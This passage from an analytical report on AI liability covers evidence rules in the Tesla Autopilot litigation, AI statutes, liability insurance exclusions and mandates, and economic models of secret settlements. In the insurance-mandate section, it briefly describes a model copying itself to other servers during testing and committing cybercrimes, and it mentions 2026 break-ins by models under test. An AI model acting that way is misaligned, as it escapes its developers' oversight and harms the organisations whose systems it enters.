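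The rule came up in Benavides because McGee had already settled with the claimants. Tesla wanted to be able to mention the settlement if a witness seemed biased, which federal law allows. The claimants relied on a Florida statute that forbids telling the jury about such a settlement for any reason. Bloom discusses the conflict in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. Neither law would let a later claimant use a company's earlier settlements to prove that it was at fault. An author suing another AI company couldn't show the jury Anthropic's settlement of $3,100 a book as proof of what a pirated book is worth, but the author's lawyer could bring it up in negotiations.

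Rule 408 covers the settlement and the talks, but not the accident that led to them. According to Midpage, Bloom let the jury hear about three earlier Tesla crashes that were similar enough to the one at trial, and excluded the others. A family suing a chatbot company could likewise try to show that the company knew of earlier suicides, even if it had settled every claim over them.

Under Rule 407, an injured person can't prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a step the company took afterwards that would have made the injury less likely. The usual justification is that companies might otherwise put off repairs. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger alerts for inattentive drivers. Daily Journal explains that people who had crashed earlier could not present the recall as an admission of fault.

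A claimant can still use a later repair to contradict a witness, or to prove that the repair was feasible if the company denies it. A company can easily avoid the second exception by accepting that the repair was feasible. In a case against Ford over the front of one of its cars, Ford's expert accepted that a stronger bumper was feasible and disputed only whether it would have been useful. The appeals court agreed that the jury should not hear about Ford's later designs (FindLaw).

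The protection has gaps for AI because it covers only changes made after the injury, and developers change their products constantly. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to its main chatbot on 1 October but leaves it out of an older version still in use. Someone harmed by the old version in September can't use the change as proof of a defect, but someone harmed by it in November can, because the change came before the injury.

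California's supreme court decided in 1974 that the state's rule against using later repairs as evidence of fault does not apply to strict product liability claims. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place just to keep a repair out of evidence. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco have strict liability claims, so they may be able to show jurors the safeguards that OpenAI added after the deaths. A federal court would probably exclude the same evidence.

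Rule 407 generally doesn't protect a company from evidence of what its competitors did. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors in 2025, while families were suing it. If another companion app still allows such chat and a child comes to harm, the family can point to Character.AI's change to show that a safer design was feasible. They don't need to know what Character.AI paid or why it made the change. A confidential settlement that leads to a visible change can therefore affect a later court case even if no one mentions the settlement.

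### When a whole industry is careless

Competitors' practices are also evidence of the standard of care, and they can help either side. They helped OpenAI in the Walters case, but in a small industry the defendant may itself have set the common practice.

The standard case on whether following industry custom is enough to show reasonable care is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast in 1928. Neither had a working radio, although other tugs had picked up the storm warnings and taken shelter. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though most tug owners did not supply radios, because reliable sets were cheap and an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting them. He thought that what companies usually do is good evidence of reasonable care, but that courts ultimately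 decide what care is required.

A claimant can use Hand's reasoning against AI developers who all skip the same cheap precaution. The reasoning is harder to apply when the precaution is expensive, has side effects or hasn't been shown to work. A radio was a known device that did one thing well, whereas a classifier that detects suicidal users will miss some of them and wrongly interrupt other users.

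Autopilot is somewhere in between. The Chamber is right that camera monitoring and road restrictions were uncommon in 2019, but General Motors had been selling both since 2017 in its Super Cruise system, which watches the driver's eyes and works only on mapped highways. Like radios in 1928, the features were feasible but not customary. It is less certain that they would have prevented this crash, since McGee might have dropped his phone even while steering for himself. Banner shows that compliance with industry standards still matters a great deal for punitive damages in Florida, because those require much worse conduct than negligence.

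### Guidance as evidence

The best-known American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and describes how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI. A later supplement covers generative AI.

A claimant can offer NIST's framework as evidence of what a careful developer does, and a developer can offer its compliance as evidence that it was careful. The court can accept or reject either argument. The framework mostly describes a process and sets few numerical limits, so it is more useful for showing that a company never tested for a risk than for deciding whether its test results were good enough. Guidance binds a company only when something else, such as a statute or an insurer's terms, makes it binding. Texas's 2025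 AI law gives limited legal effect to NIST's guidance by providing a defence to a company that discovers its own violation while substantially following the framework.

Claimants can use AI companies' published safety policies in a similar way. Courts often let them show that a company broke its own rules, but generally hold that this doesn't prove negligence by itself. If it did, a company could best limit its legal risk by keeping its policies vague.

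*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts also examine the AI system, treating its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The system's design would then be evidence about the people who built it. The Benavides jury did something similar when it considered how easily a driver could clear a strikeout, so the proposal may require less new law than its name suggests.

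### Two California statutes and a European directive

California has gone beyond guidance with two laws that took effect in January 2026. One of them, SB 53, covers developers of the largest models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The state can now enforce a published policy that previously served only as evidence, but only for disasters on that scale.

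SB 243 addresses much more ordinary harms, those from companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In California, breaking a safety statute can also create a presumption of negligence if the injury is the kind the statute was meant to prevent. A developer that ignores SB 243 is therefore in a much weaker legal position than one that ignores NIST's guidance.

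These laws can affect cases in places where they don't apply. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) predicts that claimants elsewhere will cite statutes like SB 243, and the European Union's new product liability directive, as evidence that a risk was foreseeable and a safeguard was reasonable. EU member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while American families have to argue that point case by case. It also helps claimants who can't get evidence. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The Benavides claimants got the collision snapshot only after years of trying and with a hacker's help. Under the European rule, Tesla's failure to produce it could have shifted the burden of proof to Tesla much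 sooner.

The directive also addresses the Chamber's worry about hindsight, since it doesn't treat a product as defective merely because a better one comes out later. But EU courts will need years to decide how to apply the directive to a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

### Is it worth waiting for judgments?

The strongest argument for judgments is that trials make facts public. The public knows how Autopilot responded to an inattentive driver because two families refused to settle. A judgment written by a judge also gives reasons that others can dispute, and a company can't withdraw a judgment when public attention moves on. If an appeals court decided whether a chatbot is a product, later families in that state would not have to argue the point again.

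Waiting for a court ruling can harm people, however. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal was still undecided sixteen months after that. If every claimant had held out for a ruling, injured people would have waited longer for compensation, and some would have got nothing. Tesla kept selling cars during the litigation, so drivers and pedestrians remained exposed to any risk the design created.

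Early rulings can also be wrong, and a binding one is hard to correct. The Florida appeals court decided Banner about five months before the Benavides trial began, so the court had none of that trial's testimony. It may well have been right about punitive damages on the evidence it had. But Florida's trial judges must now apply its reasoning to claimants who have better evidence, unless they can distinguish the facts or a higher court rejects that reasoning. A misjudged settlement does less harm, because the next company can refuse to copy it.

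Changes in technology make the delay worse for some questions than for others. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, before any court had decided whether its design was defective. A detailed ruling on which warnings that model needed might be of little use by the time it arrived, or might push developers to keep a safeguard that no longer suits their systems. Whether a chatbot is a product, and whether its output counts as protected speech, will matter just as much for later models. I think an appeals court's answer to those two questions is worth a long wait. A statute or agency guidance is likely to keep up better than a precedent on the choice of particular safeguards, because legislators can amend the statute and the agency can revise its guidance.

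## How insurers turn uncertain liability into conditions and exclusions

Insurers renew most liability policies annually, and each time they have to decide which AI claims to cover, on what conditions and at what price. They can't wait years for an appeals court to decide whether a chatbot is a product. One standard exclusion can change coverage for thousands of companies, most of which have never faced an AI claim.

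### A claim under a policy

A developer that gets a demand letter over an injury has to notify its insurer promptly. Many policies for technology companies cover claims that arrive during the policy year, and they often count a written demand as a claim. A developer that pays the sender without the insurer's approval can lose its cover for that claim, because liability policies usually forbid such payments.

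If the claimant sues, the insurer compares the complaint with the policy. Under a general liability policy, which covers bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms such as defamation, the insurer normally has to defend the whole case if the policy might cover any part of it. When the wording is unclear, insurers often defend the case but reserve the right to refuse payment later.

In federal court, the developer must give the claimant a copy of the policy near the start of the case. The claimant's lawyers then know the policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and often demand that amount.

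The insurer pays any settlement or judgment up to the limit, minus a deductible, and the developer pays the rest. At the next renewal, the insurer may charge more, require a new precaution, exclude that type of claim or refuse to renew.

### When the insurer and the developer disagree

General liability policies usually let the insurer settle without the developer's consent. In the earlier example, the developer has a 95% chance of beating a $10 million claim and would rather go to trial, because a win would save it money on other claims. An insurer that covers only this claim compares the settlement with the expected cost of a trial, which is $2 million (5% × $10 million, plus $1.5 million for the defence). If the claimant will take $1 million, the insurer settles, and the developer loses its chance of a favourable ruling.

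An insurer can also fight a case that the developer wants to settle. Suppose the developer has a 20% chance of losing at trial and owing $10 million, and its policy limit is $3 million. The claimant offers to settle for $3 million, and defending the case would cost the insurer $1.5 million. A trial would then cost the insurer $2.1 million on average (20% × $3 million, plus the defence), so it would save $0.9 million by refusing the offer. But the developer would have a 20% chance of owing the $7 million above the policy limit. Together, the two companies would pay $3.5 million on average for a trial, which is more than the settlement.

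Courts have responded by requiring insurers to accept reasonable settlement offers within the policy limit. In *Crisci v. Security Insurance* (1967), an insurer refused to settle a tenant's claim against a landlord for $9,000, although the limit was $10,000. The jury awarded $101,000, and California's supreme court made the insurer pay the $91,000 above the limit. An insurer bound by this rule must decide as if it would pay the whole award, so in the example it would accept the $3 million offer.

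The rule doesn't protect developers from punitive damages. California forbids insurers to cover them, and its supreme court held in 1999 that an insurer doesn't have to pay them even if it wrongly refused to settle. Punitive damages made up most of the Benavides award against Tesla. A developer that fears such an award has a much stronger reason to settle than its insurer does.

Policies for professional mistakes often require the developer's consent to a settlement but include a "hammer clause". Under this clause, if the insurer recommends a $1 million settlement, the developer refuses and the jury awards $4 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the developer pays $3 million. A developer that refuses to settle because it wants a precedent therefore risks its own money.

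### What an insurer needs to know

To set a price, an insurer estimates how many claims will arrive and how much each will cost. Suppose it expects one claim every two years from a chatbot company, at an average of $2 million, or $1 million a year. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. The premium would then be about $1.7 million to $2.5 million. If the insurer knew only that the average claim would cost between $1 million and $10 million, the premium could be anywhere from $0.8 million to $12.5 million.

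The insurer also needs to know what causes the claims so it can decide which precautions to require and judge whether many claims could arrive at once. Insurance works best when losses are independent, like house fires in different cities. But one faulty update to a popular model could harm thousands of users in the same week.

A confidential settlement hides the amount and most of the evidence about the cause from outsiders, but the insurer that paid knows both. Another insurer that wants to cover the same developer can ask for the developer's claims record, but a competitor's insurer can't. If an insurer contributed to the Character.AI settlements, for example, it knows what five claims over harm to children cost, while the rest of the market knows only the number of claims. Brokers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, work with many clients and probably know more than any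 single insurer.

Insurers have begun to pool some of their data on cyberattack losses, according to Trout. Doing the same for AI claims would let them learn typical payouts without learning who received them. For disasters that haven't happened, there are no claims to pool. An essay in AI Frontiers proposes copying a federal terrorism insurance programme, which describes an imaginary attack to insurers and asks them to estimate the losses.

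### The 2026 exclusions

Until recently, few liability policies mentioned AI. Trout writes that insurance brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, partly because courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurers call this unplanned exposure "silent AI", and many now want to end it.

The most influential AI exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that many insurers use. In January 2026, Verisk released three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of them.

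| Form | Harms it excludes if they arise out of generative AI | Suits it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation | Most injury and defamation suits |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Defamation suits |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies that cover products and completed work | Suits over injuries from a product |

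The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition clearly covers a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers a system like Autopilot, since a car that brakes is responding to something but not creating content in the ordinary sense.

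These forms do not change other policies. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber, professional liability, and directors and officers policies may still cover some AI losses. The insurer WR Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for professional liability and directors and officers policies. Futurism, citing a Financial Times report, says that this exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI and that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims.

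The number of policies that contain such exclusions is uncertain. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, an Australian trade report, describes insurers as having moved from "discussing to implementing" them. But in July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the three forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The lawyer Alana McMullin told the same publication that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret them. She expects insurers to adopt them quickly, but thinks some will hold back to keep customers or will cover AI for a higher premium.

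When an exclusion applies, a developer with plenty of money pays for its own mistakes, which gives it more reason to avoid them. A developer with little money still can't pay, so the main effect is that an injured person has no insurer to collect from. An exclusion can also make a developer lose sales before anyone makes a claim. As CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out, business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they have the right insurance.

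Other companies see this gap as a market. A post published by LawAI names four start-ups that offer AI cover or help insurers price it: the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. AIUC ties its insurance to audits that test a company's AI agent against a standard AIUC wrote. Armilla tests a system before insuring it, and can cover losses if the system later performs worse than it did in the tests. Policies like these turn a vague duty to be careful into a test that a company can pass or fail. The post, whose author works for AIUC, says such checks could become a box-ticking exercise.

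### What OpenAI and Anthropic can insure

In October 2025, Insurance Journal carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person familiar with the matter said the amount was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and creating a "captive", an insurer that it would own and that would cover only OpenAI. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build AI models.

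Even the higher figure would cover only a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion deal with authors. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for that deal, according to the company's October 2026 share filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The published reports don't give the insurers' share. If it was small, the settlement showed other developers that they would have to pay most of a similar claim themselves.

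The filing also warns that a single insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects a disaster. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because it agrees with what Aon's Kalinich said a year earlier.

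Sellers adds that Anthropic has promised some parties uncapped indemnities, meaning it will pay certain of their losses without limit. Those parties have more reason to rely on that promise if their own insurers exclude AI, so developers could end up bearing some of the risk that insurers drop.

### The judgment-proof problem

A judgment-proof company has less reason to prevent harm because it could never pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a firm owns $100 million and has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million (1% × $10 billion). But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million (1% × $100 million). If a $5 million precaution removed the risk, it would prevent $100 million in expected harm but save the firm only $1 million, so the firm would have a financial reason not to take it.

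The firm wouldn't choose to insure against the disaster either. Cover of $2 billion would cost at least $20 million a year (1% × $2 billion), but the loss it avoids costs the firm only $1 million on average. If a law required the cover, a $5 million precaution that halved the risk would cut the premium by about $10 million, so the firm would take it. This works only if the insurer can check the precaution and adjust the premium.

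The simple calculation leaves out future profits. If the firm's owners expected profits worth another $2 billion, a disaster that closed the firm would cost them $2.1 billion, and their expected loss would rise to $21 million, which is still far below the expected harm.

The problem is most serious for small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, a 2024 workshop paper by Amir, Chriki and Omer, describes start-ups that can sell automated legal advice to thousands of people at little cost. If the same error is repeated across users, the harm could far exceed the company's assets. The paper proposes insurance whose premiums and deductibles depend on how accurate the advice is. Well-known developers can also run out of money, as the ongoing bankruptcy of Character Technologies shows.

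In 2025, Trout judged that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company, and that many start-ups couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so a $20 billion liability would hurt it badly but probably wouldn't ruin it.

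### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

If the big developers can pay, requiring them to buy insurance needs another justification, which Trout's paper offers. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund the research.

His framework starts with a company that faces liability but has no insurance. Various distortions, including judgment-proofness, make it less careful than it should be. Buying insurance then creates moral hazard, because a company with less to lose takes even less care. The insurer can counter this by inspecting the company, charging it more for bad practices or refusing to cover it. Suppose the right level of care is 100, distortions reduce it to 70, and moral hazard reduces it further to 60. Insurance then improves safety only if the insurer's efforts add more than 10 points.

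Trout expects little benefit for small harms to customers, because customers already punish a company whose product keeps failing. A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will sell more subscriptions, but it gains much less from preventing a rare disaster that hurts outsiders. His example of such a disaster is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. The 2026 break-ins by models under test resemble a mild version of that scenario.

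He finds four main distortions in how developers treat such risks:

- Companies are racing for market share and have little time for slow safety research.
- Competitors can copy the results of safety research without paying for it.
- A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company bears only part of the cost of its own carelessness.
- The founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

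An insurer could correct some of this because it has no stake in which developer wins the race. Trout's best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Studies of pollution insurance also fit his theory. Insurance seems to have reduced large accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes made routine pollution worse.

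He doesn't expect the market to produce such an insurer for AI, so he compares two laws that would require cover.

| | Broad mandate, which Trout rejects | Narrow mandate, which he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms | A wide range, many of them small | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
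| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for risks such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Captives | Allowed | Banned if they insure only their owner |
| Likely result | Insurers wait for claims data, and the largest developers insure themselves | One specialist insurer studies the risks in advance |

The ban on captives would rule out the kind of insurer OpenAI has considered. Trout argues that a captive would share its owner's optimism and urgency. But he thinks ordinary insurers would refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the government would have to either push developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or force insurers to share the risk.

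The weakest part of the proposal is the effect of price. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or roughly 1% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. Trout doubts that the chief executive of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if the company had to hold $80 billion in cash for accidents, so a premium of this size seems unlikely to change much. An insurer's power to refuse cover would matter far more, because under a mandate a developer couldn't operate without it.

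A mutual might hesitate to use that power against its owners. Trout concedes that when courts judge care by what the industry usually does, a single insurer for the whole industry saves money by keeping that standard low. He therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm it causes even if it was careful.

### The record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much less hopeful. Their 2025 article *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* draws on the history of insurance against cyberattacks. As Trout describes the article, cyber insurers struggle to tell careful companies from careless ones, so they set prices largely by easily checked facts such as a company's size and industry. A company that improves its security may then save little on its premium.

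A more serious charge is that cyber insurance can increase harm. An insurer wants to reduce what it pays, and sometimes the cheapest way is to hide evidence. After an attack, insurers often provide lawyers, who keep damaging findings from people who might sue. If the investigators write no full report, the company may never learn how to prevent the next attack. Insurers of AI developers would have the same incentive to hide evidence, since a developer's internal test results are often the best evidence against it.

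Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the total risk fairly well. In 2017, despite the NotPetya attack and its roughly $3 billion of insured losses, they paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims and legal costs. But that figure measures profitability, not whether customers became safer, and Trout acknowledges that exclusions for catastrophes helped keep it low. His better reply is that insurers can require a precaution without pricing the risk precisely. Many cyber insurers now refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

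That precaution is cheap, well tested and easy to verify. AI developers have few equivalents so far, and nobody knows which tests would reliably predict a catastrophe. Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism therefore seems justified for the next few years, at least for the large risks that Trout cares about most. Insurers can probably do more about ordinary risks, for instance by requiring a chatbot company to test how its product responds to suicidal users.

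### Insurance terms as rules

An insurance policy's written terms are clearer than most settlements, and they apply to every company that buys the policy, including those no one has sued. A company can see in advance from Verisk's forms which claims it would have to pay itself, whereas the Character.AI settlements don't even disclose an amount. Most policies also last only a year, so an insurer can drop a useless condition much sooner than a higher court is likely to correct a bad precedent.

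But outsiders can't read many of these terms. Insurers file standard forms with state regulators, but large or unusual risks are often insured in a part of the market where insurers don't have to file their wording. A small developer can't copy the precautions OpenAI's insurers require without seeing those terms.

The terms also depend on what insurers expect to pay, which can differ greatly from the harm people suffer. An insurer that has paid several defamation claims will ask how a chatbot handles the names of real people. It has little financial reason to ask about losses too small for anyone to sue over, or about disaster losses above its policy limit.

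An insurer's condition can affect companies that never bought the policy. If most insurers require a certain safety test, the test becomes customary, and a claimant can cite that custom as evidence against a developer that skipped it. Federal rules bar a claimant from using a company's insurance to prove that it was careless, but an expert witness can still describe the precautions its competitors take.

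## Whether settlements weaken the incentive to invest in safety: the economic models

A developer that pays its own claims has to decide for itself which safeguards are worth their cost. Suppose a chatbot safeguard costs $20 million a year and prevents 20 injuries a year, each of which would do $5 million of harm. It would prevent $100 million of harm a year, five times its cost.

The developer compares the safeguard's $20 million cost with the payments it would avoid. If 30% of injured people make a claim, half of those claimants can prove their case, and the developer settles the provable claims for 60% of the loss, the safeguard saves it $9 million (30% × 50% × 60% × $100 million), so the developer doesn't buy it. If the injuries would also cost the developer $15 million through bad publicity, the safeguard saves $24 million and is worth buying.

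The low settlements account for very little of this. Of the $91 million in harm that the company doesn't pay for, $70 million falls on people who never claim, $15 million on people who can't prove their case, and only $6 million comes from settling for less than the full loss. Even if the company paid every provable claim in full, it would owe $15 million, still less than the cost of the safeguard.

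Settlements can matter much more through what other people learn from them. If secrecy cut the cost of bad publicity from $15 million to $5 million, the safeguard would save only $14 million, and the company would not buy it. But if news of public settlements led 70% of injured people to claim, the company would owe $21 million and would buy the safeguard even without any bad publicity.

### How secrecy affects a product's safety

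In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), Daughety and Reinganum modelled a company that sells a product over two periods. At first nobody knows how safe the product is. Some buyers are hurt and complain, and the company works out the injury rate from the complaints. It then either keeps the product or pays for a new one, whose safety is again unknown. The next buyers also learn the injury rate if the company settles openly, but not if it settles in secret. Secrecy also stops injured people from sharing evidence, so fewer can prove their cases.

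The company's average loss per injury is the chance that the victim has a provable case, multiplied by the cost of settling one. That cost is the harm plus the company's defence costs, minus half of the trial costs the two sides save by settling. If the harm is $10,000, the defence costs are $4,000 and the joint trial costs are $5,000, settling costs the company $11,500. If half of victims have provable cases, its average loss per injury is $5,750. If secrecy reduces that share to 20%, the average loss falls to $2,300.

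Buyers who know about a risk pay less for the product, so the company also bears the victims' unpaid losses through a lower price. Its incentive to be safe therefore doesn't fall by 60%. In the model, the company replaces a product whose injury rate exceeds the average for a new one by more than a certain margin. That margin is the cost of replacement divided by the number of buyers and by the combined loss per injury (the company's loss plus the victim's).

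Suppose there are 100,000 buyers, replacement costs $3 million, and injury rates for new products are spread evenly between 0% and 4%. A victim with a provable case keeps $7,500 of the settlement after legal costs.

| | Open settlements | Secret settlements, and the price reveals safety | Secret settlements, and the price reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's loss per injury | $5,750 | $2,300 | $2,300 |
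| Victim's loss per injury | $6,250 | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| Combined loss | $12,000 | $10,800 | $10,800 |
| The company replaces a product with an injury rate above | 2.25% | 2.28% | 3.76% |

Under secrecy, buyers may still be able to judge safety from the price. This works if the company can also use its production capacity profitably elsewhere, and a better technology earns more there. A company with a safe product can then charge a high price and accept some lost sales, while one with a dangerous product would lose too much by doing the same. The company follows the same replacement rule as under openness, but the combined loss is lower, so it tolerates slightly more injuries. The difference comes entirely from legal costs, since fewer provable cases mean less spending on lawyers.

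Here, secrecy also lowers the average safety of the products people buy, even if it doesn't make any case harder to prove. Buyers are wary of high prices, so the safest products sell less than they would if buyers knew how safe they were.

If the other use of the capacity isn't profitable enough, the company charges the same price for every product it keeps, and buyers pay according to the average safety of those products. A company whose product is less safe than average gets that same price and bears only its own $2,300 for each additional injury, so it keeps products it would have replaced under openness. In this example, the highest injury rate it tolerates rises by two-thirds.

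Some companies would do better with open settlements, because secrecy makes buyers wary and reduces sales. Daughety and Reinganum show that if secrecy didn't weaken victims' cases at all, the company would pay to make a promise of openness believable, for instance by hiring an outside auditor. The more secrecy weakens those cases, the less the company gains from openness, and if it weakens them enough, the company may prefer secrecy even if the auditor is free. Their example of such an auditor doesn't involve product injuries. General Electric once had an accounting firm monitor its turbine generator contracts to prove that it was keeping a promise about discounts. For product injuries, they found that few companies, if any, had committed to openness.

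The prospects for safety are worse when a product also hurts people who didn't buy it. These bystanders can sue, but any losses they aren't compensated for don't lower the product's price, so the company keeps dangerous products on the market too long whether or not it settles openly. Many AI claims come from bystanders, such as shooting victims, people defamed by a chatbot and organisations whose computers an AI model entered.

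### How well the model fits AI companies

The model has only one seller, so a worried buyer can't go elsewhere. Because chatbot users can switch to a competitor, a bad reputation should hurt a developer more than it hurts the seller in the model, unless users suspect that every chatbot company is hiding similar problems.

The company in the model is also strictly liable for any injury a victim can trace to its product, whereas claimants against AI developers often have to prove negligence or persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. A developer therefore probably loses less per injury than the formula gives.

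In the model, everyone knows how much an injury costs. But a jury's award for a teenager's suicide is unpredictable, and a developer that fears an enormous verdict may take more care than one would expect from the average figures.

Many people use chatbots for free, so they can't judge safety from the price. Their situation is closest to the case in which consumers learn nothing about safety from the price, which is also the case in which secrecy does the most damage. The comparison is loose, though, because a free user who gets worried uses the chatbot less instead of paying less, and the developer may lose little as a result.

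The assumption that only the company can see the injuries fits AI less well. Families who sue often quote chat logs in their complaints, and those complaints stay public after a settlement. The logs can show how a chatbot failed one person, but a buyer in the economic model needs to know how often it fails. Only the developer can count failures across all its users. Making settlements public would help only partly, because most injured people may never bring a claim.

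### What happens when the law restricts secrecy

If secrecy makes products more dangerous, legislators could ban it in settlements. The usual objection is that companies would then settle less often, since silence is part of what they pay for. Moss (2007), in *Illuminating Secrecy*, argued that a ban could instead lead to earlier settlements. No ban could effectively cover deals made before a lawsuit, so a company that wanted silence would have a reason to settle before the claimant filed one, which would also save legal costs.

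Public information about settlements could also make agreement easier by reducing uncertainty. In the earlier example of a $10 million claim, the two sides can't agree if the claimant puts her chance of winning at 45% and the company puts it at 20%. If published settlements of similar claims persuaded her that 35% was more realistic, she would accept $3 million, and the company would pay up to $3.5 million. Other effects could discourage settlement, for example if a company especially fears publicity about one large payment. Moss concluded that economists can't predict the net effect, so there is no general economic reason to oppose a ban.

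Better evidence has appeared since then. In 2018 California passed the STAND Act, which bars settlements from hiding the facts of filed sexual harassment, assault or sex discrimination claims. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 250,000 cases filed in Los Angeles. It compared the cases the law covered with other employment cases, before and after the law took effect.

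Filings of covered cases may have fallen slightly. The share of cases still open after eighteen months rose by 1% or 14%, depending on the comparison group. The number of documents and other events on the docket fell by about 4%, but this change was not statistically significant. The researchers also asked lawyers whether settlement amounts had dropped. Of the fifteen who gave a definite answer, only one thought the law had weakened claimants' bargaining position, and that lawyer estimated payments had fallen in "maybe 10%" of cases.

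Companies kept settling, but the law still let them hide the amount, and they could hide everything if they settled before the claimant filed a lawsuit or an official complaint. One defence lawyer told the researchers that the amount mattered most to protect, because "once there's a number, it starts to set a market". A law that also made amounts public might therefore affect settlements more. Harassment claims also differ from product injury claims. An AI developer may care more about hiding its internal test results than the claimant's story, which is often already public.

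Some older laws limit secrecy about dangerous products. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 voids any part of an agreement that has the purpose or effect of concealing a "public hazard" or information that would help people protect themselves from one. A Texas court rule, also from 1990, presumes public access to settlements likely to harm public health or safety, including those not filed in court. Similar bills have repeatedly failed in Congress.

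Florida's act may not fully apply in federal court, where Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. In a 1992 case against Ford, a federal judge refused to apply the act to an order protecting documents, because he saw the act as a rule of procedure for state courts. Engstrom and colleagues think the part about settlements still applies, because a settlement is a contract and state law governs contracts even if the lawsuit was in federal court. If they are right, the act could void any term in Garcia's settlement that hid information about a danger to other children, though it probably wouldn't make the amount public. Someone would first have to challenge the settlement and show that Character.AI was a public hazard. A Florida Senate committee review found that people seldom invoke the act and rarely use it against private settlements.

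### When nobody knows how much care is enough

A settlement without an admission of fault leaves the standard of care uncertain. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty can lead a company to take too much or too little care. Their 1986 article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, made the result well known.

Suppose a developer can choose among three levels of care. The medium level is best for society because its cost and the expected harm total $12 million, compared with $13 million for each of the other two. If the developer takes medium care, it has a 50% chance of being liable for the harm. The table shows what the developer expects to pay, including the cost of care, in two cases: when verdicts depend heavily on how careful it was, and when they are nearly random.

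| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Chance of liability if verdicts track care | Developer's total cost | Chance of liability if verdicts are nearly random | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1m | $12m | 95% | $12.4m | 52% | $7.2m |
| Medium | $3m | $9m | 50% | $7.5m | 50% | $7.5m |
| High | $6m | $7m | 5% | $6.4m | 48% | $9.4m |

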